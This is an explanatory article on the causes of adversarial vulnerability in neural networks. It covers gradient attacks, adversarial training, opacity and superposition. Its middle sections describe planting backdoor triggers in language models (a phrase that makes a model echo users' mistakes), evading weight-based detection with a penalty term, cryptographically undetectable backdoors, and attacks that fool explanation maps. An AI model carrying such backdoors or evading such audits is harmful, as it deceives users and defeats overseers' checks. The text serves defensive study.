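# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs: opacity, training data and architecture as causes

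## What adversarial vulnerability is, and what counts as its cause

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights. A training algorithm runs the network on labelled examples, measures its error with a quantity called the loss, and shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and flag malicious files, often very accurately. Yet a person who knows how to search can usually find a tiny change to a correctly classified input that makes the network misclassify it. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. Adversarial vulnerability is a model's susceptibility to such inputs.

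Researchers still disagree about why networks have this weakness. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted hypothesis, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reported that many proposed explanations fail to generalise and that the remaining ones often conflict. Security writers tend to blame the opacity of networks, noise and bias in their training data, or architectures that designers chose without security or privacy in mind. Others argue that the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions would produce the weakness regardless of these factors.

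### The perturbation budget

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $f(x)$ for the label the network assigns and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example when

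$$f(x)=y,\qquad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest change the attacker may make, and interpreting it requires knowing the norm, the rule for measuring size. Most work on images uses the max norm, $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single input value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets every colour value move by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, measures the overall length of the change.

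The formula omits one part of the definition, that the right answer must stay the same. Researchers rely on a small budget to ensure this, but they sometimes set it too high. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 0.7 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

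### Discovery

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), the earliest systematic work attacked linear classifiers, with spam filters as the running example, and for a time many researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to be harder to evade. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov found some evidence for this when they attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, though they had no rigorous explanation for the result.

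The explanation turned out to be a weak attack. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors, treated evasion as an optimisation problem. Their classifier computes a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker looks for

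$$x^*=\arg\min_x\, g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max},$$

and finds it by moving downhill along the gradient of $g$, stepping back to the permitted region whenever the distance $d$ grows too large. As *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) recounts, fewer than ten added keywords were enough against a linear detector, and nonlinear detectors fell as well.

The 2013 paper also set out what security researchers now call a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Biggio and colleagues distinguished an attacker with perfect knowledge of the trained classifier (later called a white-box attacker) from one who knows only its general type. The less informed attacker trains a substitute on similar data, designs an attack that works on it, and relies on the same attack working on the original classifier, which is called transfer. What the attacker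 can change depends on the application. In a PDF, for instance, removing content is not feasible, so the attacker can only add it.

Later the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change $r$, in Euclidean length, that moves an image to a chosen wrong label $l$:

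$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The search succeeded for every network and sample tested. Changes hardly visible to a person made AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. The network therefore fails on small changes in a few directions, even though it tolerates large changes in most.

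### How a gradient attack works

Finding a bad direction takes little effort for anyone who has the weights. During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes how the loss responds to each weight. An attacker runs the same calculation but holds the weights fixed, and asks how the loss responds to each input number. The answer is the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the weights. For each pixel it gives the direction that makes the network's answer worse. Under a max-norm budget there is no reason to spare any pixel, so the attacker keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full budget:

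$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it made a conventional network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM trusts a single reading of the gradient across the whole budget. If the loss surface bends along the way, the step may land somewhere harmless. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and reads the gradient afresh after each one:

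$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves the point back to the nearest permitted one if a step leaves the permitted region around the original image. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside that region. To check whether PGD misses points with much higher loss, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

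The strength of the attack matters because it determines the measured score. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still gets right under the strongest attack the budget allows:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

Nobody can test every $\delta$, so evaluators run the best attacks they have and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. A better attack would fool the network on some of these, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst-case $\delta$. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, built to resist attack, scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

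### Adversarial training

That network came from adversarial training, which means training on inputs that are attacked afresh as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging change to each example, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss on those changed examples small. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked versions with their original labels, and repeats. The trainer has to generate new attacks after each update because the update changes which perturbations do damage. The attacks also have to be strong, since networks trained on FGSM examples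 with a large perturbation budget learned to handle that narrow set of inputs and showed no robustness to PGD.

Adversarial training helps a great deal, but it can lower accuracy on clean images. In the same paper, an ordinarily trained MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, whereas the adversarially trained one kept 89.3% under the strongest attack the team tried. On CIFAR-10, the wide network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Adversarial training gave it 45.8% accuracy under attack but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. Later models have scored higher under attack, but any account of the causes of adversarial vulnerability has to explain the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

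### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in rare pockets of the input space that are hard to find by random sampling, and early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

Take a linear classifier with a score $w^\top x$, the sum of each input number times its weight. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$. With a max-norm budget, the attacker does best by moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so that every term pushes the same way. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by

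$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n .$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072, so a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, moves the score by roughly $96m$, or 96 times the average weight size. If each input instead moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, about $1.7m$, when the weights are all of similar size. Both changes look equally faint to a person, but the first has about 55 times the effect of the second. This ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with the number of inputs. The result fits the noise comparison of Szegedy and colleagues well.

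Whether a shift of $96m$ changes the label depends on how far the score normally is from the decision threshold. This distance, the margin, could also grow with $n$ if the classes differ clearly across thousands of pixels. The arithmetic alone does not rule this out, so real classifiers have to be tested. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with a budget of 0.25.

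Popular components of deep networks, such as rectified linear units, which pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones, are designed to behave almost linearly because that makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a linear attack to work on deep networks too, and FGSM did. They also tested some competing ideas, but error rates stayed high when they averaged twelve networks (91.1%), used a model trained to represent the digits themselves as well as their labels (97.5%), or trained on random noise of the same size as the attack (86% to 90%).

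*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the premise that a network is linear over the distance of an attack. A network of rectified linear units is made up of many linear pieces, and the paper computes exactly which pieces lie on the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. That line crosses many pieces, and more than lines in random directions do. This rules out the strict version of the claim, but it is weaker evidence against a looser version, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes and the effects of small changes to the input would then still add up. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), a controlled test by Li, Fan and colleagues also gave mixed results. They penalised large weights to weaken the linear effect, and found a clear relation with the network's confidence on attacked inputs but nothing conclusive about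 its accuracy.

### The three charges as security reviews state them

The linear explanation comes from people who build networks. Reviewers with a background in computer security have generally looked for other causes, and they do not agree on a list. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, covers "connectionist" AI, which mainly means neural networks. It names three root causes: lack of interpretability, dependence on training data, and enormous input and state spaces. It does not include architecture, and the point about input spaces belongs with the geometric view. By the paper's calculation, an ordinary image classifier can receive $2^{1204224}$ distinct inputs, so training never covers most of what an attacker could submit.

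On opacity, they argue that no one can translate a deep network's internal workings into terms a person understands, so defenders can notice an attack only when the network misbehaves. They worry most about poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, and about backdoors, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. In their example, a network reads a stop sign correctly until someone puts a yellow sticky note on it. They make a weaker claim about adversarial examples, saying only that opacity "aggravated" the vulnerability. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) goes further, claiming that low interpretability leads to vulnerabilities related to privacy, though it adds that understanding a model better would also help an attacker craft better adversarial examples.

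There are several arguments that training data is a cause of vulnerability. Berghoff and colleagues note that networks learn correlations and cannot by themselves tell spurious correlations from causal ones, that up to 30% of the labels in a data set may be wrong, and that developers often take data from sources they cannot vouch for. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys the properties of training data that lead to vulnerability.

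*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) contains the plainest statement that design is to blame. It says that in many cases AI systems "are designed with no considerations for security", which makes them highly vulnerable to adversarial examples. This remark appears in the introduction without experimental support, and the survey later describes the linear behaviour of networks as the established main reason. The claim is also broad. It could refer to the choice of near-linear components, to a system that accepts training data from anyone, or to a model that reveals whose medical records it learned from, and these faults need different remedies.

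Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, blame training instead. They argue that a function that resists adversarial perturbations must exist, because these perturbations do not affect human perception. Theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function, so they conclude that ordinary training fails to find the right one. The reasoning is sound but incomplete because, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out, the theorems don't establish whether any training algorithm will find such a function.

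### Four meanings of "cause"

Some of this disagreement is about what "cause" means. Goodfellow and colleagues call linear behaviour "sufficient" in one place and the "primary cause" in another, which are different claims. Four meanings of "cause" need separating because each requires different evidence.

| Sense of "cause" | Meaning | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The factor produces the weakness without help from the other suspects | Build a model that has this factor and lacks the others; attacks still succeed |
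| Necessary | Without the factor there is no weakness | Remove the factor and change nothing else; the strongest attacks fail |
| Contributing | More of the factor brings more weakness | Vary the factor alone; robust accuracy moves with it |
| Obstacle to detection or repair | The weakness is there regardless, but the factor keeps people from finding or fixing it | Give one of two teams a way round the factor, on identical models; that team finds or fixes more |

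The logistic regression on 3s and 7s shows that neither opacity nor a deep architecture is necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The model has no hidden layers and only one weight per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues print all the weights as a picture, so it is about as open to inspection as a classifier can be, yet an attacker defeats it almost every time. This example doesn't rule out training data as a cause, since the weights were learned from it.

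One counterexample refutes the claim that a cause is necessary, but supporting the claim is much harder, because the experimenter has to show that no attack works once that cause is removed. Weak attacks have misled people before, as with the PDF detector. Oseni and colleagues describe how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples by tailoring attacks to each one. So if a model seems robust after a suspected cause is removed, it needs to be tested by attackers who know exactly what changed.

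Most of the evidence in this field concerns contributing causes, and the best of it uses proper controls. Li and colleagues suspected that hard training examples distort a network's decision boundaries. They trained ten small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that all ten always got wrong. Then they trained a larger network on the full set, on the set without those images, and on the set with the same number of images removed at random. Leaving out the hard images raised accuracy under attack and slightly lowered it on clean images. Without the random-removal control, the change might have come from the smaller training set. They acknowledge that the support for their hypothesis is indirect. Several of their other tests use FGSM, which can overstate a model's accuracy under attack by ten points or more, as the CIFAR-10 figures above show.

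Opacity can make a weakness harder to repair without having caused it, but the two roles are easy to confuse. Suppose engineers get better tools for reading a network and use them to find and remove a backdoor that came from poisoned data. The network is now safer, so someone comparing it before and after might conclude that opacity had caused the weakness. To tell the two roles apart, an experimenter would plant the same backdoor in identical networks, confirm that attacks succeed equally often on all of them, and only then give the tools to one group of defenders. A fair test would also give the tools to a group of attackers, because *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* warns that attackers may gain as much from them as defenders.

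## Opacity: weaknesses that cannot be seen or repaired

A programmer who suspects that a login routine accepts a secret password can search the code for the line responsible, without having to guess the password. A trained network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights that nobody wrote, and anyone who opens the file sees only numbers. Defenders can only observe how the network behaves, which proves little. Berghoff and colleagues point out that a good score on test data gives no formal assurance that the network is correct or robust, since spurious correlations alone can produce such a score.

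The argument is strongest for faults that ordinary inputs never expose. If a fault appears on a share $p$ of inputs, then $n$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a fault that affects one input in a million, 10,000 tests miss it 99% of the time, and an attacker who plants a fault can make it far rarer. On this view, limited interpretability keeps models vulnerable because it rules out the only check that does not depend on happening to test the right input.

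### One backdoor from training to deployment

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors in small language models. The base model was SmolLM2-360M, an open model with about 360 million weights, which Khilar trained further to name capital cities. Many of the training prompts included a user's guess, and the model learned to give the right answer whatever the guess. In one of every eight examples, however, the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agreed with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model repeated the user's mistakes whenever the prompt contained that phrase and otherwise behaved normally.

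Someone who read the training data could have caught this, because the answers in it go wrong after one odd phrase. They would need access to the data but no understanding of the network. A customer who receives only the finished model can't do this check.

Testing would almost certainly have missed the backdoor. Khilar's backdoored models answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as they would without the backdoor. To expose the fault, a tester would have to guess the four-token phrase (tokens are the word pieces a language model reads), and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $5.8\times10^{18}$ such phrases.

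The next opportunity comes when the customer has the weights. Khilar's method compares the suspect model with a trusted one trained from the same base. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the two in one weight matrix, and $x_k$ the vector that represents token $k$ when it reaches that matrix. The score

$$\sigma(k)=\|\Delta W\,x_k\|$$

measures how much the extra training changed the layer's response to that token. If a layer has learned to watch for "ledger", that token should score high. The raw scores mislead, because any two models trained from the same base tend to emphasise the same tokens; the scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the scores for several clean models and asks how unusual each one is:

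$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among clean models. For the model above, "ledger" came first out of all 49,152 tokens. Across two families of models, the top-ranked word belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, and Khilar never had to run a suspect model. So inspection of the weights can work where testing fails, at least in models of this size.

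It works less well against an attacker who knows the formula. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, so that training installed the backdoor while keeping the score low. The backdoor still worked every time, but the "Quartz ledger:" trigger fell to between second and eighth place, and a second trigger, "Pelican dossier:", fell to between 161st and 863rd. An auditor with a shortlist of ten words would have caught only the first trigger.

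### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Some weaknesses provably cannot be detected, even if better tools might reveal others in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier $\tilde h$ but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any application $x$ into a nearby $x'$ that gets the opposite decision, $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, in a practical amount of time) can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing.

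One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the network and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal output. The detector may submit any inputs and see the answers, but to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, it would have to forge a signature. This is infeasible if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most of cryptography assumes. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker, so an engineer who read the network's structure might notice it.

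Their other construction allows the detector to see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the first-layer values $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no practical interpretability tool could find the backdoor. For the same reason, a classifier can't be certified as robust by inspection. A classifier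 with no adversarial examples can have a counterpart that no efficient inspection can distinguish from it, but that has an adversarial example next to every input.

The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random. A second version, for rectified linear units, assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. Khilar cites later proofs that extend the result to pretrained image networks, but notes that all assume an attacker who sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison the data has to rely on training to install the trigger, so the theorems don't contradict the 14 successes above.

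Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The defender runs the classifier on several noisy copies of each input and averages the results. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the backdoor stops working. The classifier loses some accuracy, and the method fails if the attacker can make larger changes than the defender planned for.

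### Fooling the explanation along with the classifier

Many explanation tools deal with one decision at a time. They produce an attribution map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's answer. An ordinary adversarial example often produces a strange map, so a person who checks the maps might notice the attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested whether an attacker could prevent this by solving

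$$\min_x\ \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x),c_t\big)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x),m_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term pushes the classifier $f$ towards a wrong class $c_t$. The second pushes the map $g(x)$ towards a map $m_t$ chosen by the attacker, such as the map of the unaltered image $x_0$. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

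The researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the classifier and the tool, and attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, on each of two networks. The four tools built their maps from gradients, from internal activations, with a second trained network, or by masking parts of the image. The attack produced the chosen wrong class in 96% to 100% of cases. The maps stayed close to the originals, with an average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) above 0.5 for every tool and above 0.9 for one. In another test, the network assigned an image to one class while the map matched that of a picture from a different class.

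An attack that fooled one attribution tool rarely fooled another, so a defender could use several, although an attacker could then target all of them at once. Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to each tool capturing only one aspect of how the network behaves. Their result is therefore a stronger argument against trusting attribution maps than against reading weights. But Khilar's penalty also works by adding the defender's measurement to the attacker's objective, so any published measurement may be vulnerable to this method.

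Explanations can also help attackers directly. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, show this for the simplest kind of map, the gradient of the probability $f_c(x)$ that the network gives to class $c$. With the usual loss, $L=-\log f_c(x)$, the attacker's gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{f_c(x)}\,\nabla_x f_c(x).$$

A user can calculate a gradient to see which pixels support the network's answer, and an attacker can use the same calculation to push those pixels in the opposite direction. An attacker who has the weights can do this without understanding anything about the network, so opacity barely slows the attack. The argument for inspection is stronger as a result, because opacity mainly hinders the defender, who has to know what the network has learned to remove a specific fault.

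### Repairs that began with looking inside

CLIP is a family of models that match pictures with captions, and attackers can exploit its ability to read text in images. If someone writes "Goose" on a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Most attacks use tiny perturbations, whereas this change is visible, but the photograph still shows a cat. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this weakness to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the image. They scored each head by how much of its attention fell on written text, then switched heads off in order of score. They kept only the changes that raised accuracy under attack, and stopped before accuracy on images without an attack fell by a full percentage point. Switching off at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words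 by 17 to 22 points, without retraining.

They also compared their repair with Defense-Prefix, a method that trains an extra input token without needing to locate the fault. On three sets of real photographs, the targeted repair scored higher on two (71.0% against 62.2%, and 76.4% against 71.8%) and much lower on the third (60.6% against 82.8%). Understanding the fault meant the repair needed fewer resources, but did not make it clearly better.

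Hufe and colleagues did not test the repair against attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that such attackers could design inputs that make the same heads attend to text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which describes a similar defence, lists handwriting and very low-contrast text as plausible ways to evade it. It also states that the repaired model loses some of its ability to read legitimate text.

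All these repairs depend on the weakness having a location. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) explicitly places it in a "typographic reading circuit". This is plausible for reading, which is a fairly separate skill. But if Goodfellow and colleagues are right that small perturbations work through thousands of tiny effects that add up across the whole input, there may be no part to switch off.

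Backdoors in language models are better candidates. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied a model with eight billion weights whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into a few features at a time and are meant to untangle superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Some features detected the trigger perfectly, but switching them off did not change the behaviour. Removing a different set cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

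These auditors already knew the trigger. When they trained the autoencoders on text that did not contain it, the best valid result at one late layer was a fall from 75% to 39%. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the same family of models, suggests one reason why it is hard to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger. If the backdoor works through the model's normal language machinery, an auditor looking for unusual activity may not see any.

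Once a defender knows the trigger, removing the backdoor can be fairly easy. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a short round of retraining guided by the recovered trigger cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. Finding an unknown trigger is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that sampling enough text from a backdoored model will reveal its trigger. Only one of 512 samples was related to the planted backdoor, and it would not have activated it. However, according to Khilar, a scanner that builds on this idea has found 36 of 41 backdoors without a false alarm, so the difficulty varies a good deal between backdoors.

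The most direct evidence on causation comes from repairs that Khilar tried on the same 17 backdoored models, where knowing what was in the weights made a repair much more effective. Before any repair, the attacks succeeded every time. One round of training on clean data, the usual remedy for someone who does not know the trigger, left the success rate at 99%. Editing the early layers to ignore the word that the scan had recovered lowered it to 14% on average, while editing out a random word left it at 65%.

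Opacity is therefore an obstacle to detection and repair, the last of the four senses of "cause" set out earlier, but not a source of the weakness. The backdoors existed because Khilar had poisoned the training data, and recovering the trigger did not weaken them until someone acted on it. The case for blaming opacity is weaker still for ordinary adversarial examples, because none of these repairs dealt with small perturbations, and adversarial training made Mądry's networks much more robust without anyone having to understand how they worked.

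## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Opacity and adversarial vulnerability could both result from a third property, without one causing the other. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, have proposed that this property is superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains fur" or "is in French". Storing features this way mixes them together, which would make the layer hard to interpret and let an attacker change one feature by slightly changing many others.

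### How stored features interfere

The activations of a layer with $d$ neurons are a list of $d$ numbers, or a vector in $d$ dimensions. The superposition account assumes that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the layer adds up the directions of the features present:

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i v_i .$$

The number $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. To read feature $j$, a later layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$:

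$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

Each product $v_j^\top v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. If all the directions are at right angles, every cosine is zero and the reading is exactly $a_j$. But a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If $M$ is larger than $d$, some cosines are not zero, and the reading of feature $j$ picks up traces of other features, called interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also require in their definition that each feature's strength can still be recovered approximately from $h$. Otherwise the network has lost the features instead of storing them.

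Networks can tolerate some interference because features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input. Only a few terms of the sum are then active at once, and the network can filter out the small amount of interference that remains by treating any reading below a threshold as zero. Tolerating interference lets a network represent many more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. The output layers of many networks have to use superposition because they have more possible outputs than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens using 4,096.

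Suppose that a target feature overlaps 100 others, each with a cosine of 0.1 (an angle of about 84 degrees), and that an attacker may change the strength of each feature by at most 0.05. Changing the target alone moves its reading by 0.05. Changing all 101 features, each in the direction that raises the target's reading, moves it by

$$0.05+100\times 0.1\times 0.05=0.55 .$$

If the other 100 features changed by the same amount in random directions, they would typically contribute only about 0.05 in total. A filter designed to remove interference from ordinary inputs may not stop the attack. If an ordinary input activates two of the 100 features at full strength, 1, the interference is 0.2, and a threshold of 0.3 removes it. The interference from the attack exceeds that threshold even though no feature has changed by more than 0.05.

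Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to linear classifiers, with pixels in place of overlapping features. The elevenfold gain depends on the max-norm budget. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best attack moves the reading only about 1.4 times as far as changing the target alone ($\sqrt{1+100\times0.1^2}$). Real attackers can change features only indirectly, by changing pixels, so the damage depends on how far a small change to the pixels can shift many features at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the errors build up because features corrupted in one layer are the inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

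### Networks small enough to measure

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, were the first to test the connection. Their network squeezes a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, sets negative values to zero. Because the researchers choose the features, they can measure exactly how many the network has stored. In a network without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ that restores the first feature is $(1,0,0,0,\dots)$. With superposition it looks more like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$, and each small entry gives an attacker another way to alter that feature.

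Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a Euclidean length of 10% of the average input's. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They added that unlimited training data might not remove the weakness, because superposition is the best solution to the training objective when features are sparse. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that do not involve it.

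Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Nobody can set the amount of superposition directly, so they controlled it through sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature appears in the inputs. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present in every input at one extreme and in a tenth of inputs at the other. Sparser inputs led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

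Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect, since inputs with fewer active features should be harder to attack. They also ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training to make networks robust while keeping the sparsity the same. The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they compared closely, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

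The robust networks often resisted attack better than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to exploit than others with the same number of features per dimension. Adversarial training may also help in ways unrelated to superposition. If so, we can't use its effect on robustness to measure how much superposition matters.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

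Researchers can't count the features in a real network because nobody has a list of them. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. They trained these autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and the rest adversarially with increasing perturbation budgets. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 features for each reconstruction. At a given sparsity, they rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

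They infer that a lower error suggests less superposition, because a layer with more superposition has more features to capture and more overlap between them, which makes them harder for the autoencoder to separate. They know of no other change that would lower the error, but one possibility is that the activations of robust networks vary along fewer directions. That would make the activations easier to reconstruct, whatever the angles between the features. Stevinson and colleagues found that low-dimensional activations in image classifiers can even occur with more interference.

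The experiment also tests only whether changing robustness affects superposition. Establishing the causal claim would require reducing superposition in a real network and finding that attacks become harder. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to do this and therefore cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains.

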